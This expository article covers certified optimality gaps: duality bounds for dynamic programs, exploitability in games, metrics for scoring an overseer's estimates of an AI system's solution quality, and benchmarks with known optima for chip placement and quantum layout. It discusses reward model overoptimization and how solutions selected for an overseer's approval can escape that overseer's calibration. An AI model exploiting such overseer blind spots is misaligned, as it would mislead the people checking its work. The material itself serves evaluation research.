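E[*r*(α)] = E[*r*(α) − π(α)] ≤ E[max over *a* of {*r*(*a*, ω) − π(*a*, ω)}]

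The equality holds because the penalty averages zero for such a policy. The inequality holds because, in each scenario, the best sequence of actions does at least as well as the one that α picks. This is the counterpart of weak duality in linear programming, with the penalty in the role of the multipliers. The right-hand side is also practical to compute, because once a scenario is fixed, nothing in it is uncertain, and finding the best actions is an ordinary optimization problem like those in the previous section.

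A badly chosen penalty weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. If the seller paid only half the penalty above, waiting would bring her 7.5 when the offer is 10, and she would still sell today when the offer is 0. The bound would then be 6.75, which is looser than 6 but still correct.

### Where penalties come from

In a problem with many periods, the usual penalty charges the decision-maker for good luck at each step. Let *V̂* be some estimate of how much each state is worth. The penalty at time *t* is

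πₜ = *V̂*(next state) − E[*V̂*(next state), given what the decision-maker would ordinarily know at time *t*]

If the reward at that step is uncertain, it is added to *V̂* in both places. When *V̂* is the true value from the Bellman equation, the bound equals the optimum in every scenario, as in both rows of the seller's table. A bound is needed only when the true values are unknown, so in practice *V̂* comes from a simpler model.

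Brown and Smith tested how well a rough penalty works on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A shop orders stock over five periods without knowing the demand. It pays 2 per unit ordered and, in most periods, 1 per unit left over and 9 per unit of demand it can't meet at once. With highly variable demand, the optimal policy costs 607.14 on average. A shop with perfect foresight would order exactly what it was going to sell, so it would pay only for the units themselves, on average 124 of them at a total cost of 248. The optimal policy has a certified gap of 145% relative to that lower bound.

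Under the simple penalty they chose, the shop still foresees the demand, but in each period it pays the average cost of leftover stock and unmet demand for its chosen stock level, instead of the actual cost. This cancels the benefit of foresight within each period but ignores the benefit in later periods. It still raised the bound to 599.85, which is 99% of the optimum, and reduced the gap to 1.2%. Larger problems show a similar contrast. In a study of natural gas storage that Brown and Smith review, the penalized bound was typically within a few percent of what the policies earned, while the bound without a penalty was sometimes more than twice as high.

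Another option is to allow less foresight. In a second version of the shop problem, prices and average demand also change over time. Without a penalty, perfect foresight gave a bound of only 47% of the optimal cost, but the bound rose to 99% when the shop could foresee the changes in prices and average demand but not the demand itself. Each scenario still contains some uncertainty under this limited foresight, so finding the best actions takes more work.

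### Many small problems with a shared limit

Weakly coupled problems consist of many small problems that would be easy to solve separately but have to share a limited resource. Brown and Smith give the example of a retailer that can display only a fifth of its products at a time, and learns how well a product sells only by displaying it. If each product could be in 100 states, five products together could be in 10 billion.

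Lagrangian relaxation separates the products by replacing the shelf limit with a rent for each place on the shelf, much as the charges in the Held-Karp bound replaced the rule of two links per city. The retailer may display any number of products, but it pays rent for each one and receives a rebate equal to the rent on every place on the shelf. A policy that keeps to the limit never pays more rent than it gets back, so it earns at least as much as before. The relaxed optimum is therefore an upper bound on the original optimum for any rent that isn't negative. It is also easy to compute, because each product needs only its own small dynamic program.

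The retailer can also use the rents to set a policy, ranking the products by how much displaying each one would add and filling the shelf from the top of the list. With five products and one place, this policy earned an average of 224.27 over 12 periods. The Lagrangian bound was 239.43, a certified gap of 6.3%. Brown and Smith then used the values from the Lagrangian relaxation as *V̂* in a penalty and let the retailer foresee each product's average demand. This lowered the bound to 225.71 and the gap to 0.6%, so most of the original gap was due to the first bound being loose.

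A penalty built in this way never makes the bound worse than the Lagrangian one, and sometimes makes it much tighter. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (Ye, Zhu and Zhou, 2014) gives an example where the Lagrangian bound can be arbitrarily loose while the penalized bound is exact. The improvement matters less when there are many products. With 50 products and ten places, for example, the Lagrangian bound alone gave a gap of 0.9%.

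### Using a large gap to improve the policy

Comparing a policy's choices with those of the decision-maker with foresight can help show whether a large gap comes from the policy or from the bound. Brown and colleagues did this for a stock-ordering problem in which the market could weaken without warning. Their simple policy ordered too much, while the decision-maker with foresight cut orders before demand fell. The comparison suggested a better estimate of each state's value that accounted for a possible weakening of the market.

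Chen, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, turned this kind of trial and error into an algorithm:

1. Estimate what the current policy would cost from each state, and use these estimates as *V̂* in the penalty.
2. Compute the resulting lower bound on the cost from every state, not just from the starting one.
3. Use these bounds as the new *V̂*, and repeat until they stop rising.
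4. In each state, choose the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and bound on later costs.

With exact calculations, the bounds never get worse from one round to the next, and they reach the true values after at most one more round than there are periods. For large problems, Chen and colleagues have to estimate the bounds by simulation at a sample of states and fit a formula to the results, so the algorithm may stop short of the optimum. They tested it on a trader who must buy fixed amounts of three assets over 20 periods while her own purchases push up the prices. They began with four standard heuristics and measured each gap as a percentage of the policy's cost:

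| Starting policy | Cost at start | Gap at start | Cost at end | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of a simplified model | 325.5 | 18.9% | 272.8 | 1.3% |
| Linear-programming approximation | 433.3 | 40.4% | 272.4 | 1.1% |
| Looking one step ahead | 324.8 | 18.6% | 272.4 | 1.1% |
| Approximate dynamic programming | 285.6 | 8.2% | 272.7 | 1.3% |

The final results show where the original gaps came from. The optimum lies between roughly 269 and 273. The first policy in the table started 61 above its bound, and at least 52 of that was due to the policy being suboptimal. In the shop example, the policy was optimal, so the whole 145% gap came from the bound.

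Bounds can also save work during the search for a policy. Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell (2017), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds*, added them to Monte Carlo tree search, the method that game programs such as AlphaGo use to look ahead. If the upper bound for an action is below the value of the best action found so far, their program doesn't explore it, just as branch and bound discards a subproblem. They proved that the search still converges to the optimal action. In tests that used 7,000 real trips in New Jersey to plan a ride-sharing driver's route, the program considered far fewer actions at each step and looked further ahead than the standard method.

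### Exploitability

How much a policy earns in a game depends on its opponent. A program that beats every available opponent may still have a weakness that none of them has found. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the usual measure of a policy is exploitability. The value of the game is what a player can guarantee with optimal play, and a policy's exploitability is how far below that value it earns against the opponent who does best against it.

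In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value of the game is 0 and the optimal policy is to play each move a third of the time. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average of ¼ point per round. No other reply does better, so the policy's exploitability is ¼.

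When the value of a game is unknown, one policy for each player is enough to bound it. The first player can guarantee whatever its policy earns against the worst opponent, so that amount is a lower bound on the value. The most that any opponent can earn against the second player's policy is an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, both policies are nearly optimal. A large number of possible policies doesn't by itself prevent us from finding these bounds, because once one player's policy is fixed, finding the best reply is a problem for a single decision-maker.

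In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used exploitability to show that they had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, heads-up limit Texas hold'em. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average against their program. Showing this required computing the best reply exactly. In larger games, researchers often have to train an opponent to look for weaknesses instead. The policy is at least as exploitable as the amount that opponent wins on average, but a stronger opponent might win more, even if this one wins nothing. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's shortfall, but certifying its quality requires an upper bound.

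### What simulation does to a certified gap

The lower bound on the Korean tour holds with certainty. A bound from simulation is an average over sampled scenarios, and so is the estimated value of the policy, so the certified gap is only a statistical estimate that holds with a given level of confidence.

In the seller's problem, the average payoff of "wait" over 100 simulated scenarios has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.5, so the estimated shortfall from the bound of 6 could easily be 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. In a very small sample, "wait" may even appear to beat the bound. Halving the error takes four times as many scenarios. With a good penalty, we need far fewer scenarios. If we subtract the penalty from the payoff of "wait", the result is 5 in both possible scenarios, and the best choice with foresight is worth 6 in both, so a single scenario shows the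 shortfall of 1 without any sampling error. In practice the penalty is only approximate, but it can still remove much of the sampling error.

The retailer with five products shows that a small gap can be misleading. The reported gap of 0.6% comes from a difference of 1.44 between the bound and the policy's average value, but the bound's standard error is 2.41. Brown and Smith estimated this bound from only 100 scenarios because each one took a long time to compute. If the errors in the two averages are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to about 6.3, or 2.8% of the bound. They also computed a looser bound of 227.95, which was quick enough to run on 1,000 scenarios and had a standard error of 0.59. The same calculation for that bound gives an upper limit of about 5.4, or 2.4%. The looser bound is therefore slightly stronger evidence that the policy is good.

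More scenarios don't help if the optimization within each scenario is wrong. For a lower bound on cost, the program has to find the cheapest actions possible with foresight. If it stops at a solution that is only better than similar ones, the computed cost is too high, so the bound may be too high and the policy may look better than it is. This was a risk in the trading example, where the solver was not guaranteed to find the cheapest actions. Chen and colleagues checked their result with a simplified penalty that let them solve each scenario to a guaranteed optimum, and the bound was almost the same, at 269.47. In the journal version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) propose a similar check for a wider class of problems. Another safeguard is to replace the optimum in each scenario with a proven bound on it. Brown and Smith did this for the retailer by relaxing the shelf limit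 a second time, within each scenario. This made the final bound somewhat looser but kept it valid.

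## How to score an overseer's estimate against a certified gap

An overseer needs a good estimate of the gap to decide whether to accept an AI system's route, but only needs to identify the best route when choosing among several. An overseer can be good at one task and bad at the other, so researchers should report several measures.

Suppose an AI system offers four routes for the same deliveries. The researchers know the optimum, but the overseer doesn't and has to estimate each route's gap:

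| Route | True gap | Estimated gap | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | +2 points |
| B | 4% | 2% | −2 points |
| C | 6% | 7% | +1 point |
| D | 9% | 8% | −1 point |

### Signed error and calibration

The signed error is the estimated gap minus the true gap, in percentage points. A negative error is optimistic, because the overseer believes the route is closer to the optimum than it is. The four errors in the table average zero, so this overseer is neither too generous nor too harsh on average. The average absolute error is 1.5 points.

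A calibration curve can reveal patterns that an average hides, such as harshness toward good solutions and generosity toward bad ones. To draw one, researchers collect estimates on many instances, group the solutions by estimated gap, and plot the average true gap in each group. If the solutions that the overseer puts at 5% have an average true gap of 5%, and the same holds for every other estimate, we can take the estimates at face value. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) avoids choosing the groups by hand. It fits a curve that never falls, merging neighboring groups wherever a higher estimate goes with a lower average true gap.

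A score should measure how well an overseer tells good solutions from bad ones, as well as how well calibrated the estimates are. Suppose half of the AI system's solutions have a gap of 2% and the other half a gap of 10%. An overseer who answers "6%" every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good solution from a bad one. Another overseer who says 1% for the good solutions and 5% for the bad ones is too optimistic by 3 points on average, but is much more useful because doubling the estimates makes them exactly right.

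Gneiting and Resin's method separates these two kinds of error:

mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the variance of the true gaps, which is 16 here. Discrimination is the part of that variance the estimates could explain after the best possible correction. The overseer who always says 6% scores 0 − 0 + 16 = 16, and the overly optimistic one scores 13 − 16 + 16 = 13. The totals are similar, but a correction can remove all of the second overseer's error and none of the first's. The correction is safe only while the overseer keeps making the same errors, and those errors may change when a stronger AI system produces the solutions.

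### Scoring with only a bound

Suppose an AI system finds a route of length 108, a solver has proved that no route is shorter than 100, and the shortest known route has length 104. The optimum is then between 100 and 104, so the true gap is at least (108 − 104) / 104, or 3.8%, and at most (108 − 100) / 100, or 8%.

If the true gap is certified to lie between 3.8% and 8%, an estimate of 2% is too optimistic by at least 1.8 points and at most 6. An estimate of 12% is too pessimistic by at least 4 points. An estimate of 5% may be exactly right, so researchers can't count it as an error. Scoring the overseer against the middle of the range would be a mistake, because nothing makes that value more likely than the others. Over many instances, researchers can average the smallest and largest possible signed errors separately, which gives a range for the overseer's average error. The calibration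 curve likewise becomes a band.

This method cannot show that an estimate is too optimistic when the AI system outperforms every other available method, because the system's own route is then the best known and the true gap could be zero. The bound can still show that an estimate is too pessimistic, as it did for the 5% estimate of the world tour. But optimism is the more dangerous error in an overseer, and testing for it requires either a proven optimum or solutions that are clearly worse than the best known one.

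Researchers also have to decide what to ask an overseer who is unsure. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, studied a similar problem at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. They wanted to score forecasts of when a river would flood, but for some forecasts they knew only that the river had not flooded within seven days. They showed that a score can still reward honest forecasts of the median time, or of an interval with a stated probability at each end, but not of the average time, which depends on when floods occur after the seventh day. Their result doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes one cutoff for all cases and the range of possible gaps differs between instances. It still suggests asking the overseer for a median, meaning a gap that the true one is equally likely to be above or below.

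An overseer can instead estimate the probability that the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. For the route above, the gap is certain to be more than 3% and at most 10%, but we don't know whether it exceeds 5%, so an estimate for that threshold can't be scored. An overseer who gives a 70% chance that the gap exceeds 3% gets a Brier score (the squared difference between the probability and the outcome) of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, where 0 is perfect.

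Some certificates take so much work to produce that researchers can obtain only a few. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model fails by combining a few human labels with many labels from a model judge. The human labels show how often the judge is wrong, which helps correct for its errors on the rest. The same approach could estimate what share of an AI system's routes have gaps above, for example, 5%. This assumes that the overseer errs equally often on certified and uncertified instances, which is doubtful if the certified ones are easier.

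### Ranking accuracy and recovery

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of solutions to the same instance that the overseer puts in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The overseer in the table orders five of the six pairs correctly, or 83%, and reverses only A and B.

Recovery measures what such mistakes cost when the overseer has to pick one solution:

recovery = (average gap of the candidates − gap of the chosen one) / (average gap − smallest gap)

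The four routes have an average gap of 5%, which is the expected gap from choosing at random. The best route has a gap of 1%, so a perfect choice would gain 4 points. The overseer picks B, the route with the lowest estimate, and gains 1 point, for a recovery of 25%. Picking A would have given 100%, and picking D −100%. Recovery is low despite the good ranking accuracy because the one mistake involved the best route.

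Recovery doesn't depend on the optimum, so researchers can calculate it from the routes' costs alone, even if they have no useful bound. But it doesn't show whether any of the candidates is good. Four routes with gaps of 31, 34, 36 and 39% would also give a recovery of 25% if the overseer picked the second best.

An overseer who can add up the legs of each route can rank all four perfectly without any judgment. Ranking accuracy and recovery are therefore informative only when the overseer can't easily calculate the objective. This is often true of policies, which may need a long simulation to evaluate. For routes, researchers can prevent easy calculation by showing maps without distances.

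### A large test of recovery

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the answers came from Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and its highest-scoring answer counted as its choice, with ties broken at random. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores. Many developers would accept that correlation, but the judge's recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, while random choice would pick it for about a quarter.

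Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had poor answers from every model, and the judge's scores reflected this, but that didn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27. Similarly, an overseer who knows only that large routing instances tend to have larger gaps could achieve a high correlation across instances without being able to tell which of two routes for the same instance is better.

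The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so about two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg also asked the judge directly which answer was better, and this raised recovery from 21.1% with scores to 61.2%. These figures are not comparable with the main result, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Direct comparison did worse than scoring in a small test with four candidates in which the judge compared every pair. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with scores to 12.3% with comparisons over 100 prompts, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6% over 40.

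Recovery also depends heavily on the candidates. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set in the main test raised the correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other answers apart. To be compared fairly, overseers should therefore score the same candidates, and those candidates should be close in quality. Correcting the scores with a calibration curve made almost no difference to recovery, because the correction doesn't change which answer scores higher.

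Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only proxies for true quality, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the reference. Reference errors are unlikely to explain everything, because recovery was still only about 30% on 512 math problems with objectively right or wrong answers. Problems with provable optima would remove the doubt, because each candidate's exact objective value can be computed and the certificate shows how far the best candidate is from the best possible solution.

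### Why the chosen solution tends to be overrated

The overseer's errors in the table average zero, but the chosen route, B, is 2 points worse than estimated. This tends to happen whenever someone chooses by estimate. A route can have the lowest estimated gap because it is good or because the overseer underestimated its gap, and usually both are partly true. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option is worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

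Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write *g* for a route's true gap and *ĝ* for its estimated gap. Let "pick" be the route with the lowest estimate and "best" the route with the lowest true gap. Then

*g*(pick) − *ĝ*(pick) ≥ *g*(best) − *ĝ*(pick) ≥ *g*(best) − *ĝ*(best)

The first step holds because no route has a smaller true gap than the best one, and the second because no route has a smaller estimate than the pick. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average, so the pick's true gap is on average at least as large as its estimate.

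The effect can be large. Suppose ten routes all have a gap of 6%, and the overseer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. According to Smith and Winkler's figures, the most favorable of ten such estimates is too favorable by 1.54 standard deviations on average, so the chosen route will seem to have a gap of about 1.4%. The average error is 0.85 standard deviations with three routes and 1.03 with four.

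If the routes differ in quality, the lowest estimate partly reflects a better route. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate of the chosen item's quality as

σ · √(1 − λ) · *m*

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, λ is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from true quality, and *m* is the factor above, such as 1.54 for ten items. If λ is one half, the overseer overrates the chosen route by about 3.3 points. The route is also about 3.3 points better than the average candidate, so choosing by estimate is still worthwhile, but it delivers only half the improvement that the estimates promise.

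Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, and to move less reliable estimates further. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language model leaderboards, found that this kind of correction made the winners' results less inflated, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank. Averaging estimates from more overseers also helps, but it reduces only the errors they don't share. Arbuzov calculates that if the biases of 12 evaluators have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

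Testing the selected version again on new questions is often the simplest check. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions, and with 256 questions it was 1 to 5 points higher. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

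New questions help because lucky results on the old ones don't carry over. For the same reason, anyone who picks the best of ten policies by simulation should simulate the winner again with new scenarios. A second look by the same person probably helps less, because an overseer who overrated a route for looking tidy on the map would tend to overrate it again for the same reason.

### Selection from thousands of candidates

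In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when selection goes much further. Developers often choose or train a language model's answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, had a small one pick the best of *n* answers, and scored the pick with the gold model. As *n* increased, the small model's score for its pick kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

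Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary ones. It is about 0.8 for the best of 4 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the small model's size and training data. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to 60,000.

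Random errors alone can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, answers with higher scores are always better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those in the small model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in training, the small model may give extremely long ones high scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

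The usual checks can fail to catch this second mechanism. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, but the option it recommends delivers none of the predicted benefit. Optimization leads to an option with few data, where the model is most wrong. Testing on held-out data does not prevent this. Similarly, an overseer's calibration curve for ordinary solutions may not apply to solutions that an AI system has selected for the overseer's approval.

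Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. √(log *M*) grows very slowly, by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest model, log *M* fitted the data almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

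In a simplified theoretical model, Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the spread in quality among answers, *K* is the amount of selection (*d*² in the earlier formula), and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the term for the data, considering more candidates can't raise this limit, although the chosen answer will go on looking better. If human overseers are similar, the number of candidates they can usefully choose from depends on how much they have learned about what makes a solution good.

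Both studies measured quality with another reward model, so neither could show how far the chosen answers were from the best possible ones. With certified optima, researchers could have an overseer choose the solution it estimates to be best from samples of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, then report the chosen solution's true gap and the signed error of the overseer's estimate for each sample size.

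## Test instances built around a known optimum

Scoring an overseer requires many instances with a known optimum, and proving the optimum of an existing instance can take a huge amount of computation, as it did for the 85,900-city tour. Engineers who write chip-design software avoided this by choosing the best answer first and building an instance around it, so they know the optimum even for instances that no solver could handle. When they ran leading design tools on such instances, the results fell far short of the optimum.

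### The PEKO circuits

A chip can contain hundreds of thousands of modules. Electrical connections called nets join them in pairs or larger groups. Placement software decides where each module goes, usually aiming to use as little wire as possible. It estimates a net's length as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains the centers of all the net's modules. If neighboring modules are one unit apart, a net between two neighbors has length 1, and a net that joins a square block of four has length 2.

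Chang, Cong and Xie, in *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms* (2003), built test circuits called PEKO, short for "placement example with known optimal wirelength":

1. They placed modules of equal size in a grid as close to a square as possible.
2. They copied the number of nets of each size from a real circuit and started with the largest nets.
3. For each net, they picked a module with few nets so far, drew the smallest possible rectangle around it that would hold enough modules, and joined the modules inside.
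4. They removed the positions and gave the placement tool only the list of modules and nets.

Their example has nine modules in a three-by-three grid. Two nets join four modules each and have length 2, two join three modules each and also have length 2, and six join pairs of neighbors and have length 1. The total is 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. In any layout, a net of *k* modules has a length of at least

⌈√*k*⌉ + ⌈*k* / ⌈√*k*⌉⌉ − 2

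where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Every net in the grid already has this minimum length, so no layout can have a total below 14. Adding up the minimum lengths amounts to a relaxation in which a module may stand in a different place for each of its nets. Here the original layout matches the relaxation's bound exactly.

A researcher named Boese had proposed a similar construction earlier but never tried it out. Chang and colleagues made 18 circuits with between 12,506 and 210,341 modules, and another 18 that were ten times as large. They tested three academic tools and a commercial one, QPlace from Cadence:

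| Tool | Average gap | Worst gap | Average gap on larger circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPL | 46% | 66% | 71% |
| QPlace | 84% | 96% | 88% |
| Dragon | 109% | 150% | 128% |
| Capo | 138% | 153% | 154% |

The last column covers only the circuits each tool could finish, from 6 of the 18 for Dragon to 16 for QPlace. On the smaller circuits, mPL used about a fifth less wire than the next-best tool. Comparing only the four tools would have shown that mPL was clearly the best, but not that it still used 46% more wire than necessary.

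Cong, Romesis and colleagues (2007) report in *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* that the excess in these early tests was 60 to 150% or more for many leading tools. By the time they wrote, newer tools had reduced it to about 12 to 40%.

### Why real circuits hid the excess wire

Engineers can also add up the minimum lengths of the nets in a real circuit, with allowances for modules of different sizes, and the sum is a valid lower bound. But the nets in a real circuit need the same space, so usually no layout can give all of them their minimum length. If a tool used twice as much wire as the bound, engineers couldn't tell whether the layout was poor or the bound was weak. Circuits of this size were too large to search for the true optimum, so engineers could only run several tools on the same circuit and see which used the least wire.

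PEKO circuits avoid this problem because their bound is exact, but that exactness makes them awkward for testing an overseer. Anyone who recognizes a PEKO circuit, including an AI overseer that has read about the construction, can calculate its optimum from the list of nets without judging the layout.

### More realistic circuits

Chang and colleagues acknowledged that good results on their circuits might not guarantee good results on real ones. All PEKO modules are the same size, the optimal layout packs them with no empty space, and every net joins nearby modules. Real chips combine large blocks with tiny cells, leave empty space for wiring, and have some nets that cross much of the chip.

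A follow-up called PEKU added long nets to the PEKO layout. With these nets, the layout may no longer be optimal, because moving some modules might shorten the long nets by more than it lengthens the others. A tool's true gap from the optimum may therefore be larger than its excess wirelength over this layout.

Cong and colleagues restored the proof of optimality in a set of circuits called PEKO-MC. They started with a layout that an existing tool had produced for a circuit based on an IBM design. They kept the layout fixed and changed the nets until it was optimal, leaving about 60 to 70% of the nets as they were. To include long nets, they used monotone chains, which are sequences of nets that lead from one fixed point to another without turning back. If two fixed contacts are 10 units apart horizontally and 6 vertically, a monotone chain between them has a total length of 16. Moving the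 modules in between cannot shorten the chain, because it must still cover both distances. Every net in a PEKO-MC circuit either has its minimum length or belongs to such a chain, which proves that the layout is optimal.

The three tools that Cong and colleagues tested did very well on these circuits, with results never more than 7% above the optimum. The researchers think the chains made the task easier, because a module in the middle of a chain has many equally good positions.

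Another set, PEKO-MS, adds empty space and large blocks of realistic sizes among the small cells. Its construction lets a few nets be slightly longer than their minimum. Adding up these excesses proves that the layouts are within 3% of the optimum in most cases and within 8% in all. These bounds are tight enough to measure a large gap. If a tool uses 20% more wire than a layout that is at most 3% above the optimum, its true gap is between 20% and 24%. In early 2007, the best of nine tools used an average of 20% more wire than these layouts, and the worst used 251% more.

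The critics of PEKO were therefore partly right. Tools of the same generation produced results within 7% of the optimum on one kind of circuit and far above it on another, and it is still unclear which result, if either, predicts the gap on a real design.

### Where the loss arises

Because Cong and colleagues knew a near-optimal position for every module, they could test the stages of a placement tool separately. Most tools first spread the modules roughly over the chip and then fix their exact positions. They took a PEKO-MS layout, moved the modules slightly out of place, and ran only the final stage. When 5% of the chip was empty, the final stage of a tool called mPL6 added about 10% to the wire length, compared with 61% for the whole tool, so the rough stage caused most of the excess. When 40% was empty, the final stage accounted for 22 of the 51 percentage points added. These shares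 are only estimates because the two stages affect each other.

The tools handled the long nets well, and most of the excess wire came from many small errors in the short ones. When Cong and colleagues added chains of long nets to a mixed-size circuit, the average excess fell from 30% to 10% for APlace and from 29% to 13% for mPL. Much of that fall may have occurred because the long nets made up 57 to 68% of all the wire, so the same excess in the short nets became a much smaller share of the total.

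Plots of these small errors, measured as each module's distance from its best position, showed whole regions shifted in the same direction. Even when every module was close to its best position, a tool often had to move a large group together by a small amount to save any more wire. A human overseer who inspects such a layout one area at a time might find nothing to correct and conclude that it is nearly optimal, although nobody has tested whether this happens.

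Jason Cong and Kirill Minkovich at UCLA also applied the approach to logic synthesis, the step that turns a description of what a chip should do into a network of basic components. EEJournal (2006) reported that the synthesis tools they tested produced circuits that were on average 70 times as large as the known optimum. It noted that these were academic examples and that the gap might be smaller for real designs.

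### Quantum circuits and QUEKO

In 2020, researchers applied the same approach to quantum computing. A quantum circuit is a list of operations, called gates, on quantum bits, or qubits. On many machines, a gate that acts on two qubits works only if they are physically connected. A layout tool assigns each qubit in the circuit to a place on the machine. If two qubits must interact but aren't connected, the tool inserts SWAP gates, which exchange neighboring qubits until the two are connected. Extra gates take time and add errors, so the tool tries to minimize either the number of SWAPs or the circuit's depth, which is the number of time steps the circuit takes.

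Tan and Cong (2020), in *Optimality Study of Existing Quantum Computing Layout Synthesis Tools*, introduced circuits called QUEKO, whose optimal depth is known. To build one with a depth of 20, they:

1. chose a chain of 20 gates that the machine can run directly, each sharing a qubit with the one before, so that no two of them can run at the same time;
2. added more gates between connected qubits in the free places of those 20 time steps;
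3. renamed the qubits at random to hide the original arrangement.

The chain proves that the circuit needs at least 20 steps, and undoing the renaming gives a layout that takes exactly 20 with no SWAPs.

On a 16-qubit machine, the average depth ranged from about 1.5 times the optimum for the best of four tools to 12 times for the worst. On Google's 54-qubit Sycamore, it ranged from about 5 to 45 times the optimum for the three tools that could finish. Tan and Cong had expected better results after more than a decade of work on such tools. They contrast this with chip placement, where the leading tools' results were at most about twice the optimum on circuits with over two million modules. Tan and Cong ran the quantum tools with default settings, so an expert user might have obtained better layouts.

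QUEKO's obvious weakness is that its circuits never need a SWAP. A tool can solve them by searching for a way to fit the circuit's pattern of interactions onto the machine's pattern of connections, a standard problem in graph theory. *Benchmarking Quantum Circuit Transformation with QKNOB Circuits* (Li, Zhou and Feng, 2023) argues that this can skew comparisons in favor of tools that begin with such a search. The paper's alternative, originally called QUEKNO, uses circuits with SWAPs built in. The built-in solution is probably close to optimal, but there's no proof that it is, so it serves as a reference solution, like the PEKU layout.

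The known optimum of a QUEKO circuit is also valid only for the machine the circuit was built for. *Dependence-Driven, Scalable Quantum Circuit Mapping with Affine Abstractions* (2025) reports tests of QUEKO circuits on other machines. On the largest circuits, a new tool inserted 18% fewer SWAPs than one rival and 47% fewer than another. Those figures rank the tools, but the minimum number of SWAPs was no longer known once the circuits were moved to a different machine.

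### QUBIKOS and necessary SWAPs

Ping, Lin and colleagues (2025) solved both problems in *Assessing Quantum Layout Synthesis Tools via Known Optimal-SWAP Cost Benchmarks* with circuits called QUBIKOS, which need a known, nonzero number of SWAPs. If a machine's qubits form a line, for example, each has at most two neighbors, so a circuit in which one qubit must interact with three others needs at least one SWAP. On other machines, they make a qubit interact with all its neighbors and then with one more qubit. They also add gates that keep the better-connected places on the machine occupied, so that moving the first qubit to one of them doesn't help.

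A circuit that needs ten SWAPs has ten blocks of this kind. Ping and colleagues order the gates so that each block has to finish before the next can begin. Otherwise, some gates from different blocks might run at the same time, and one SWAP might serve two blocks. With this ordering, the circuit needs at least one SWAP per block, and the built-in solution uses exactly one. They also ran an exact solver on 800 small circuits with one to four SWAPs, and it confirmed the intended number every time.

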